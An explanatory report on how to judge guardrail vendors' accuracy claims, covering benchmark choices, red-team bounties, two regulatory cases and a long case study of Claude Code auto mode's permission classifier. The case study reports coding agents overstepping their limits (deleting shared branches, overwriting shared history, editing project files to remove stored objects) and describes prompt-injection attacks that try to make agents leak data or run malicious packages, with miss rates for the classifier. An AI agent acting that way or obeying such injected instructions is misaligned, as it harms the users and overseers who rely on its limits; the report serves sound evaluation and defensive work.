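Other choices make the test less like a deployment. Artificial Analysis used 7,232 single prompts and no model replies, so the results don't cover output filtering, long conversations or tool calls. It also weighted the three datasets equally. ToxicChat supplied 5,083 prompts and XSTest 450, so a typical XSTest prompt affects the main score about eleven times as much as a typical ToxicChat prompt. Equal weighting is a reasonable way to stop one dataset from dominating, but hand-written trick questions like XSTest's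 would make up a much smaller share of most companies' traffic than of the score.

Artificial Analysis wrote its own policies for guardrails that need the user to supply one. Its policy for Google's ShieldGemma covers more than the four categories of harm that Google advertises. A low score could therefore mean that ShieldGemma is poor at detecting those four categories or that the test included harms outside them. A deployer with a narrower policy would need to rerun the test with that policy.

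Artificial Analysis says the work is not a full benchmark launch and that future tests should cover agents, images, and policies supplied at run time.

### When the tester has its own product in the race

Red Hat sells a platform for running AI models that includes guardrails. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares these guardrails with a group of models called Jev decision models on safety, cost and speed. Platform companies are well placed to measure cost and speed because they run these systems for customers.

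A company that tests its own product against another company's may unintentionally favour its own. Its engineers know which settings suit their own guardrail, but they may run the other one on defaults that few customers would keep, such as Check Point's strictest policy. A company with experience of production systems may also run a test that doesn't resemble production. For example, Red Hat's September 2026 test of a prompt-injection classifier used roughly equal numbers of safe and risky prompts.

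White Circle, which offers guard models, built its own benchmark, *CircleGuardBench*. It released the benchmark alongside two of its models, which it says outperform ShieldGemma, Meta's Prompt Guard and OpenAI's tools "across all key metrics". White Circle chose the benchmark's 17 categories of harm, created the jailbreak versions of harmful questions and designed the scoring formula.

White Circle's test partly covered content that its rivals weren't built to detect. Its categories include academic cheating, animal cruelty and labour exploitation, a much wider range than ShieldGemma's four. Meta built Prompt Guard to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, so it isn't meant to flag a plain question about poaching. White Circle's result may be accurate but irrelevant to a deployer who wants Prompt Guard only to detect those attacks.

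White Circle's scoring formula also affects which guardrail ranks higher. It multiplies the accuracy measures together, then adjusts the result for processing errors and speed. A perfect guardrail that runs at the slowest acceptable speed scores 0.70. A very fast one with an F1 of 0.95 on each of three measures and no processing errors would score about 0.86 (0.95³), ranking higher despite making more mistakes. That ranking might suit a live chat service, but a company that screens documents overnight would probably prefer the slower guardrail.

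White Circle used three language models, from Google, Anthropic and xAI, to label the responses in its dataset, and discarded any response that received conflicting labels. Using other companies' models reduces the risk that the labels favour White Circle's own guardrails, but discarding the disputed responses makes the test easier.

In an invented example, a vendor that runs a leaderboard can gain an advantage just by ranking products by F1 on a balanced test, where half the prompts are attacks.

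| Product | Attacks caught | Safe prompts blocked | F1 | Acceptable requests blocked per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 15% | 0.85 | 149,850 |
| B | 60% | 1% | 0.75 | 9,990 |

The last column assumes that 1 request in 1,000 is an attack. Product A ranks first on the leaderboard, but on that traffic it would block fifteen times as many acceptable requests as B and catch only 250 more attacks per million requests. Many deployers would choose B. If A's vendor runs the leaderboard, it can steer those deployers to the wrong product while publishing only accurate figures.

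Vendors' tests can still be useful, because competitors have a strong incentive to find each other's weaknesses and some of their findings will be right. Fomin works for a security vendor, yet in Fomin's study Prompt Guard 2 outperformed Fomin's own probes at the same false positive rate. Results that go against the tester's interest deserve extra weight. For other results, a deployer should first check whether the data and settings are public, because a biased choice is much easier to spot when the tester discloses it.

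### What hours of attack can support

Vendors often cite how many people spent how many hours attacking the guardrail, sometimes for a cash prize, and report that few or none got through. This kind of test can be more realistic than a benchmark in one important way, because people can learn from each refusal and try something else. Attackers who adapt to a defence often do far better than fixed test sets suggest.

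The result of an outside test depends on who the testers were and how much time, access and incentive they had. In Anthropic's test of its prototype classifiers, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. If every hour had the same independent chance of success, the rule of three would put that chance below about 1 in 1,000. Two hundred similar attackers, each spending five hours a week, could then find about one universal jailbreak a week.

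A deployer would learn more from the distribution of testing hours and the participants' experience than from the total, which works out at about 16 hours per active participant. If an attack takes one skilled person 100 hours of continuous work, a test with 3,000 hours spread across 183 people could easily miss it, while a test with ten people who each spent 300 hours might find it. Skill matters as well, since outside experts tested a later version of the classifiers and found a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's bounty participants had missed.

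The results of a bounty also depend on whether participants report what they find. Someone who found a working jailbreak in the prototype test and valued it at more than the top prize of $15,000 could have kept it secret, and the public result would have looked the same. This is probably rare among invited participants, but the number of submitted reports can't rule it out.

A red team's success rate per query doesn't measure how often a guardrail fails on real traffic, because it depends on how many failed attempts the testers made and whether they stopped once they had succeeded. Red-teamers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries to Anthropic's newer system. If the person who found it had sent the same prompt another 10,000 times and it had worked each time, the rate would have been about 1 in 21 with the same guardrail. Red teaming also leaves out ordinary customers, so it can't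 show how many of them the guardrail would wrongly refuse.

### Two accuracy claims that authorities examined

Authorities have occasionally compared an AI vendor's accuracy claim with the evidence behind it. They did so in two American cases, although neither product was a guardrail. Workado sold a detector of AI-written text, and Pieces Technologies sold software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment.

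Workado advertised that its detector could tell human from AI writing with 98.3% accuracy. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the company hadn't built, trained or tested the model behind it. The FTC's *Complaint* traces the model to an undergraduate thesis by students in Norway. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and posted their test results online. Workado took the 98.3% from their results on academic text, while its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing.

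The evidence behind the claim therefore came from outsiders. The students tested on data they had kept out of training, and the FTC doesn't allege any flaw in their measurements. They also tested the model on non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5%. Workado applied a sound result to the wrong kind of writing, a mistake that a more independent tester wouldn't have prevented.

The figure most often quoted against Workado is the model's recall, not its overall accuracy. According to the complaint, the model caught 53.2% of AI-written, non-academic texts. In its announcement, the FTC said that independent testing showed an accuracy of just 53% on general-purpose content, and an official compared the product to a coin toss. The students who developed the model did that testing themselves, so it was independent of Workado but not of the developers.

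If the 74.5% and the 53.2% came from the same test, and half the texts in it were AI-written, the model wrongly flagged about 4% of the human texts, where a coin toss would flag 50%. The product was still far less accurate than advertised, but its mistakes would matter less to a teacher worried about false accusations than to an editor worried about missed AI text.

The FTC approved the final order by 3 votes to 0 in August 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires the company to have reliable evidence for any future claim about how well its detectors work. Workado must also keep a written explanation of why its test data, including the mix of data, suit the expected uses, which means it has to justify the assumption that its tests resemble deployment.

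Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying that such tests can count as evidence but that the order already addressed the conduct in the complaint. That seems right here, since Workado already had someone else's test but lacked a reason to think it applied. However, customers may not see such reasons. The FTC's earlier summary in the Federal Register, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), described a duty to post a statement about the evidence online, but the final order does not include one.

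The Pieces case is harder to assess because the authorities published no competing figure. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, and at least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patients' data in real time. The Texas Attorney General's settlement announcement (2024) describes the company's metrics as "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had not misrepresented its hallucination rate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

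To demonstrate such a low rate by sampling, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one severe hallucination, according to the rule of three. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. The rate would also depend on how reviewers defined "severe". If 1 summary in 1,000 contained a hallucination and reviewers judged 1% of those severe, the rate would be 1 in 100,000. If stricter reviewers judged 10% of them severe, it would be 1 in 10,000 for the same software.

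WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that the settlement requires Pieces, for five years, to support any metric it advertises for its generative AI products in one of two ways. It can disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.

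An audit could well be better protection than a published method against an invented or miscalculated number, but it may be less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether the number applies to its own patients. If the company had tested only on adults' records, a children's hospital could learn that from a published method but might not learn it from an audit that confirmed the number.

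## A case with several kinds of evidence: Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits files, runs commands and uses outside services for a developer. It originally asked for approval before most of these actions. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks them instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026.

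Anthropic and outside researchers have tested auto mode on staff traffic, synthetic attacks, live sessions and independent benchmarks. The published miss rates for the full system range from under 6% to 81%. Most of these rates can be correct at once because each covers different actions under different rules.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic described the design in March 2026, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code sorts the agent's actions into three groups:

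1. It allows actions that only read or search files.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can review and undo them with version control, software that records every change.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the case before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead the classifier. They also don't receive tool outputs, because an attacker would plant instructions there. A separate probe scans those outputs and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

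In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent tries to delete a batch of branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent then looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

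### Anthropic's March figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on three datasets.

| Test data | Items | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the overreaching actions the first stage caught.

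The 0.4% comes from a large sample of real work, so sampling error is only about 0.1 points either way. Whether it carries over to customers depends partly on their settings. By default, the classifier treats only the code repository in use as trusted, but customers can add their own servers and storage. Anthropic doesn't say which settings its staff used. A company that never added its own systems might see more false alarms.

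Anthropic also doesn't explain how it established that the staff's calls were harmless. If nobody checked, 0.4% is really a flag rate.

The 17% is the most relevant figure for a developer worried about an overeager agent, because the agent attempted these actions during real work. It is also the least precise, since nine misses in 52 cases give a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%, using a formula suited to small samples. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

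In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

The 5.7% figure for data leaks has a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but Anthropic generated the attempts, which included sending sensitive data to outside websites and hiding passwords in web addresses. It provides little evidence about cases where an agent misreads a vague request.

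Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all approval prompts, but "arguably a regression" for people who reviewed every action carefully.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent test in April 2026, in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The user's aim was always clear, but its limits were not always clear. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" is fairly specific, while "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets could cover other people's jobs.

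An answer key listed the items the agent was allowed to change in each task. The researchers ran the tasks in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools, then extracted 253 actions that changed something. A language model compared each action with the answer key. A person checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
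| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier saw | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that it did not see | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The unchecked file edits explain part of the 81.0% miss rate. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often edited the project file that listed the jobs or stored objects. Claude Code allowed these edits automatically because the files were inside the project folder. But even if the classifier had seen and blocked all 51 unsafe edits, auto mode would still have missed 64 of the 142 unsafe actions (45%).

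How much the file edits matter to a deployer depends on where its systems keep their settings. In the benchmark, removing a line from a local file counts as deleting the stored object, but at many companies, editing such a file would delete nothing from cloud storage. Other teams keep their server settings in project files that software applies automatically, so an unchecked edit could do real damage. The exemption remained after the April test. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October paper that used version 2.1.288, notes that file operations already allowed inside the working folder still skipped the classifier.

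One of the four kinds of task, deleting stored files, also accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Across the other three, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unsafe actions, or 64%.

Ji and colleagues describe the difference between their results and Anthropic's as sensitivity to the workload, and do not think the two contradict each other. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work in which an agent happened to go too far, while the benchmark deliberately puts permitted and forbidden items side by side so that a small misreading leads to a violation. Ji and colleagues warn against extrapolating from their results to production traffic.

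Their abstract attributes both of Anthropic's figures, the 0.4% and the 17%, to "production traffic", but the 17% comes from the 52 curated cases, and the 0.4% describes only use by Anthropic's staff. A reader could easily mistake the 17% for a precise estimate from a large random sample of customers' sessions.

The test also compared whole tasks with and without auto mode, using the same model. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely with no checks and 42 with auto mode. The benefit was small partly because the classifier also blocked some permitted work. In tasks involving production or other shared systems, it blocked 35% of safe actions, compared with 9% in the low-risk tasks, and still missed 75% of unsafe ones.

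### The same tasks on a newer version

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, reused the 128 tasks in November. They tested Claude Code 2.1.311, with newer models as both agent and classifier, alongside OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They counted only actions that reached each product's checker, so their miss rate is more comparable to the earlier 70.3% than to the 81.0%.

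Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%), a difference that could be due to chance. It missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions, while Codex missed 93% and Qwen Code 80%.

The 54% comes from only 24 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The classifier's decisions also varied between runs. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions under the original requests, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

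The study's main contribution is an explanation for the misses. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't state that limit.

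The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests, such as a rule that the agent could delete only a named owner's files. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 to 2 of 24, and its false positive rate fell from 42% to 2%. When the agent redid all the tasks with the rules stated, it proposed no out-of-scope actions, and the share of tasks ending in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

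So a large part of the original miss rate reflects a mismatch between the benchmark's policy and the one the classifier could see. That doesn't fully excuse the misses, because Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a colleague's files seem to fall under that rule. Real users also leave limits unstated. A company can reduce the problem by writing its rules down, but probably not as much as the researchers did, because they copied their rules from the answer key.

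The damage an agent does depends on how many unsafe actions it attempts as well as the share the classifier misses. The agent in the April study sent 91 unsafe actions to the classifier, and the newer one sent 24 on the same tasks. The studies labelled actions differently, so the comparison is rough. But a deployer could see less damage from a newer version even if its classifier were no better.

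### Actions that a task doesn't need

A test can also measure which actions auto mode would allow if the agent proposed them. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo and generated thousands of actions that the tasks didn't require. For a task to update a rent payment, for example, the extra actions included checking the account balance and sending money to an attacker.

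The researchers weighted each action by the harm it could do, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible transfer. With this weighting, auto mode allowed 30% of the unnecessary actions, while four research systems allowed between 8% and 13%. Auto mode also allowed every action needed for 74 of 581 planned attacks.

This is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because Anthropic designed auto mode to block destructive, irreversible or external actions, not every unnecessary action. *Ajar* counts an unnecessary balance check against auto mode, though few developers would want that check blocked. Auto mode also reduced the share of tasks completed only from 92.4% to 89.0%, whereas one of the research systems reduced it by 35 points with the same deciding model.

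The setup was also unusual because the researchers made the agent propose a particular action by putting an instruction in its system prompt. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action, presumably because the user appeared to have asked for it. But the 74 attacks suggest that the classifier would have let some harmful transfers or messages through if an injection had persuaded the agent to attempt them.

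### Paid testers against the classifier

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic presented its case for changing the default. It compared auto mode with how users actually respond to Claude Code's permission requests, 97% of which they approve. A classifier doesn't have to be very good to do better than a user who approves requests without reading them.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured, and approving the command did no damage. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands. Its totals imply this breakdown:

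| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. The testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

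The result for human reviewers may not apply to people protecting their own systems. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose if a database disappeared. A developer responsible for a bank's payments would probably read more carefully, at least for a while. The study included no group of careful reviewers, so it can't show how auto mode compares with them.

The classifier's 89% probably overstates how well it handles harder cases, where something in the conversation resembles consent. Such cases accounted for most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March. The commands in this study were clearly dangerous, and the user had presumably asked for nothing like them. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used only 20, each shown to about 50 testers, the classifier's result would rest on just 20 commands, despite the large number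 of testers.

The comparison also leaves out false positives. The 0.4% rate from March suggests that they are rare, but it comes from an earlier version and different traffic.

Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

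### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had requested it. A rating of 7 meant harm as serious as deleting rows from a production database.

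Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity which the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is more realistic than the experiment in one important respect, because the users had real work at stake.

But the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison can change depending on how often the pipeline flags each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious unintended harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. The comparison reverses if the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the flag rate for each mode.

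Users also chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic had advised against replacing careful review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. If people followed that advice, the manual sessions would have included more work on systems where mistakes are serious, making auto mode look safer than it is. But auto mode sessions may run longer and give the agent more chances to do harm, which would bias the comparison against auto mode. A randomised trial would deal with both problems.

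Blocked actions in live use are weaker evidence still. Anthropic cites the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block, as a sign that the classifier is "doing real work". But if each session had about 26 reviewed actions and the false positive rate was 0.4%, false positives alone would produce a block in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic's three examples from its own staff are more informative about what auto mode can stop. In one, auto mode prevented the agent from shutting down processes that were training AI models on hundreds of chips. The examples don't show how many similar actions auto mode missed.

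### Apollo Research's re-test

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

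The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks of the same kind. The rate covers both the shared attacks and the unseen ones, so Anthropic might have lowered it just by fixing the examples it had been given. But on the unseen attacks alone, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would have missed 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or about 7.8%.

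Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Anthropic doesn't report the number of attacks or the effect on false positives. A stricter classifier could have produced the same improvement by blocking more legitimate work.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

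Anthropic also commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to measure resistance to prompt injection. The firm wrote 72 scenarios and kept them from Anthropic. Each injected an instruction to do something harmful, such as sending private data to an attacker. The firm ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3/720, or about 0.4%, on the success rate. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same trick in the same setting. If each trick either always works on a model or never does, the repeats add no information, and the upper bound for the 72 distinct trials is 3/72, or about 4%.

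The lower bound is reasonable for a deployer who expects attacks exactly like these 72. A deployer who wants to know what share of new scenarios might succeed should use the higher bound of about 4%, and even that assumes the new scenarios come from the same source as the old ones. Repeating scenarios does help when an attack works only occasionally.

Some of the attacks did work against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with that product's automatic review: 42 of 720 succeeded, or 5.83%. Those 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42, so the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded would be more useful than the percentage.

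The result is also weak evidence about auto mode, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With every permission check switched off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models at 720 attempts each, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, and auto mode could have prevented at most those two. Anthropic says readers should treat the results as a measurement of the underlying models, partly because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection instead of the vendors' products.

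The attackers also didn't adapt to auto mode. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Willison asked for more independent confirmation. He also described an attack that auto mode might not stop, in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing the code. A researcher later reported successful attacks on auto mode in a small laboratory test. Gridinsoft's *Claude Code Auto Mode* says that test can't be used to estimate ordinary users' odds of compromise.

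### Safer than clicking, or safe for production

Anthropic wrote in August that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. Only two of its published results, the tester study and the flagged sessions, compare auto mode with people. The other tests are more relevant to whether a company could use auto mode to protect its production systems without anyone reviewing the agent's actions.

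| Evidence | Safer than habitual clicking? | Safe for production systems? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 staff tool calls | No evidence on misses | Suggests few interruptions, for work like Anthropic's |
| 52 overreaching actions | No matching human figure | Counts against it: 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | No human figure | Partial support, for leaks of this kind |
| Ji and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | No human figure | Counts against it where requests leave limits unstated |
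| *Ajar* | No human figure | Counts against relying on the classifier alone |
| 1,053 testers | Strong support, for clearly dangerous commands | Counts against it: 11% missed |
| Flagged sessions | Moderate support, depending on flag rates | Counts against it: some serious harm still occurred |
| Apollo Research | No human figure | Shows improvement, but 7% of attacks still passed |
| Trajectory Labs | No human figure | Supports model and auto mode together, against fixed injections |

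Whether a miss rate is acceptable depends on how often the agent overreaches and what it can access. If a company's agents attempted 20 destructive actions a year and auto mode missed 17%, three or four would go ahead. That might be tolerable on test servers with good backups, but not on a hospital's patient records. The published evidence doesn't include how often any customer's agents attempt such actions.

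The evidence also covers only Claude Code. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps, and noted that the August data didn't cover them. People who use those apps for email or documents may give the agent different tools and vaguer instructions.

For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. Its study suggests that such reviews would catch little if they came after 50 routine requests. They may work better when they are rare, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Auto mode might leave people more attentive to the few requests that matter by handling the routine ones, but Anthropic hasn't tested this.

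## What disclosures would let a deployer judge transfer

Anthropic could fill several gaps in its evidence on auto mode with one sentence each. For example, it could state how often its safety pipeline flagged sessions in each mode. These disclosures would help a company judge whether the results apply to its own systems.

A realism claim depends on four premises: the guardrail had the reported error rates in the test, the test resembles deployment, the deployed system is the one the vendor tested, and conditions will stay similar. A disclosure is useful if it lets a deployer check one of these premises. The table lists such disclosures, with sample entries for an invented guardrail.

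| Disclosure | Premise it helps to check | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Counts with intervals | Measured rates | 12 of 12,000 acceptable requests flagged: 0.1% (0.05% to 0.17%) |
| Label agreement | Measured rates | Two reviewers per item, kappa 0.81, disputed items kept |
| Overlap with training data | Measured rates | No exact copies, 0.4% near copies |
| Data source and dates | Resemblance, stable conditions | Four retailers' assistants, March to May 2026 |
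| Selection rule | Resemblance | Random sample of all requests, before any filter |
| Policy text | Resemblance | Full rules, with borderline examples |
| Base rate | Resemblance | 0.2% of sampled requests broke the rules |
| Results by language, domain, length and channel | Resemblance | Separate counts for each group |
| Attacker effort | Resemblance | Six testers, 40 hours each, who saw every refusal |
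| Version and threshold | Same system | Version 2.4, threshold 0.7 |
| Full error curve | Same system | Both error rates at 20 thresholds |
| What the vendor did not test | Resemblance | No Arabic, no tool results, nothing over 8,000 words |

### Checking the measured rates

A deployer can't tell from a percentage alone how large the test was. One false positive in 1,000 requests and 100 in 100,000 both give a rate of 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.003% to 0.56% for the small test and from 0.08% to 0.12% for the large one. A deployer who can tolerate a false positive rate of 0.2% could rely on the large test but not on the small one.

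Vendors should also state what population a confidence interval describes. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, which covers benchmark statistics. As the IET, a British engineering institution, explains, the publication separates accuracy on a fixed set of test items from accuracy across a broader population of similar tasks. A guardrail that judges 450 of 500 fixed prompts correctly is exactly 90% accurate on those prompts. That figure is only an estimate of its accuracy on other prompts, and the estimate is more uncertain if the 500 prompts came from 20 templates. NIST demonstrates its methods on 22 language models and three benchmarks, none of which tests guardrails.

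Label quality matters more as error rates fall. Suppose a guardrail flags 10 of 10,000 requests that reviewers labelled acceptable, for a false positive rate of 0.1%. If six of the ten are real violations that the reviewers missed, the rate is 0.04%. Experts can recheck those ten quickly, and the vendor should report both rates.

### Checking the resemblance

The data source, dates and selection rule together show whose traffic the vendor tested. "Real customer requests" could describe a random sample of last month's traffic or 500 messages that an older filter flagged in 2023.

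Deployers need the full policy text that the labellers used, because category names are too vague. For example, the November 2024 version of Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety describes a scale that rates harmful content at severity 0, 2, 4 or 6. Level 2 includes low-intensity depictions and material that explores a fictional world, such as a game. A games company could infer from this that blocking everything at level 2 or above would probably block ordinary fantasy combat.

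To interpret an accuracy figure, deployers need the base rate, which here means the share of test responses that were correct. On the Bedrock Guardrails product page, AWS advertises a check that identifies correct model responses "with up to 99% accuracy". If 99% of the responses in a test were correct, a check that approved everything would also be 99% accurate.

For attacks, the deployer needs to know who tried, for how long, and whether they could see each refusal and adapt.

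A list of what the vendor didn't test keeps a deployer from misreading gaps in the results. If a table of results has no row for Arabic, a reader can't tell whether the vendor tested Arabic and found nothing worth reporting or didn't test it at all.

### Checking the system

A version number and a threshold let a deployer reproduce the tested settings. A full error curve, which gives recall and the false positive rate at many thresholds, also helps a deployer who wants a different threshold.

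Some products let customers draw part of this curve. In AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*, a jailbreak check returns a severity score of 0.6 instead of just a verdict, so a customer with labelled examples can try many cut-offs. Microsoft's four severity levels allow only three useful cut-offs. Lakera suggests using a separate endpoint, which returns detailed results, to see what the guardrail would flag at each sensitivity level.

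Speed can also affect error rates. When Red Hat tested its prompt-injection classifier on a laptop, the median decision took 45 milliseconds, but the slowest 5% took at least 294 milliseconds. With a 200-millisecond limit on the same hardware, at least 1 prompt in 20 would time out. The deployer's software would either let those prompts through unscreened or block them, and the classifier's published recall would not reflect either outcome. Red Hat reports the delays and the number of processing errors alongside the accuracy figures.

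### Reweighting a vendor's results

Results by slice (a group of similar requests, such as all those about code) are the most useful disclosure for a deployer whose traffic differs from the vendor's. If slice *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of acceptable requests and has a false positive rate *f*ₖ, then

overall false positive rate = Σ *w*ₖ*f*ₖ

In this invented example, the vendor mostly serves everyday chat and the deployer is a chemical company.

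| Slice | False positive rate | Vendor's share | Adds | Deployer's share | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 0.1% | 90% | 0.090 points | 20% | 0.020 points |
| Code | 0.5% | 9% | 0.045 points | 30% | 0.150 points |
| Chemistry | 5% | 1% | 0.050 points | 50% | 2.500 points |
| **Overall** | | 100% | **0.19%** | 100% | **2.7%** |

The vendor could truthfully advertise that the guardrail wrongly flags 0.19% of the vendor's acceptable requests, but the deployer should expect it to wrongly flag about 2.67% of their own, which is about 14 times the vendor's rate.

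If the chemistry figure is imprecise, so is the deployer's estimate. If the vendor tested 10,000 acceptable requests in its usual proportions, only 100 were about chemistry. Five false positives in those 100 give an interval of roughly 2% to 11% for the chemistry false positive rate. The deployer's overall rate could then be from about 1.2% to 5.7%, even if the other rates were exact. A vendor that expects customers to reweight its results should test many more items from rare slices than their share of traffic.

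The deployer also has to estimate the mix of subjects among its own acceptable requests. Sorting a random sample of 400 by subject would give the chemistry share to within about 5 percentage points, and an error of that size would change the overall estimate by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

Reweighting assumes that the error rate within each slice is the same for the vendor and the deployer. This can easily be false, because a slice can contain very different requests. Suppose 80% of the vendor's chemistry requests are school homework, with a false positive rate of 2%, and 20% are about industrial synthesis, with a rate of 17%. Together they average 5%. If only 10% of the deployer's chemistry requests are homework, its chemistry rate is 15.5% and its overall rate is 7.9%, not the 2.7% that reweighting gives.

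The assumption can also fail when features combine. A guardrail might handle long documents well and chemistry well but wrongly flag long chemistry documents. Separate results for length and subject wouldn't show this. The two companies might also disagree about which chemistry questions are acceptable.

A small test can reveal a serious failure to transfer. The deployer could run 300 of its own acceptable chemistry requests through the guardrail. It should see about 15 flags at the vendor's rate and about 46 at 15.5%, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

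If the vendor publishes an error curve for each slice, the deployer can also check whether a different threshold would help. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false positive rate on chemistry from 5% to 1% and recall from 90% to 70%. Applying that threshold only to the company's chemistry assistant would reduce the overall false positive rate to about 0.7%. The company could then decide whether that reduction justifies missing more violations.

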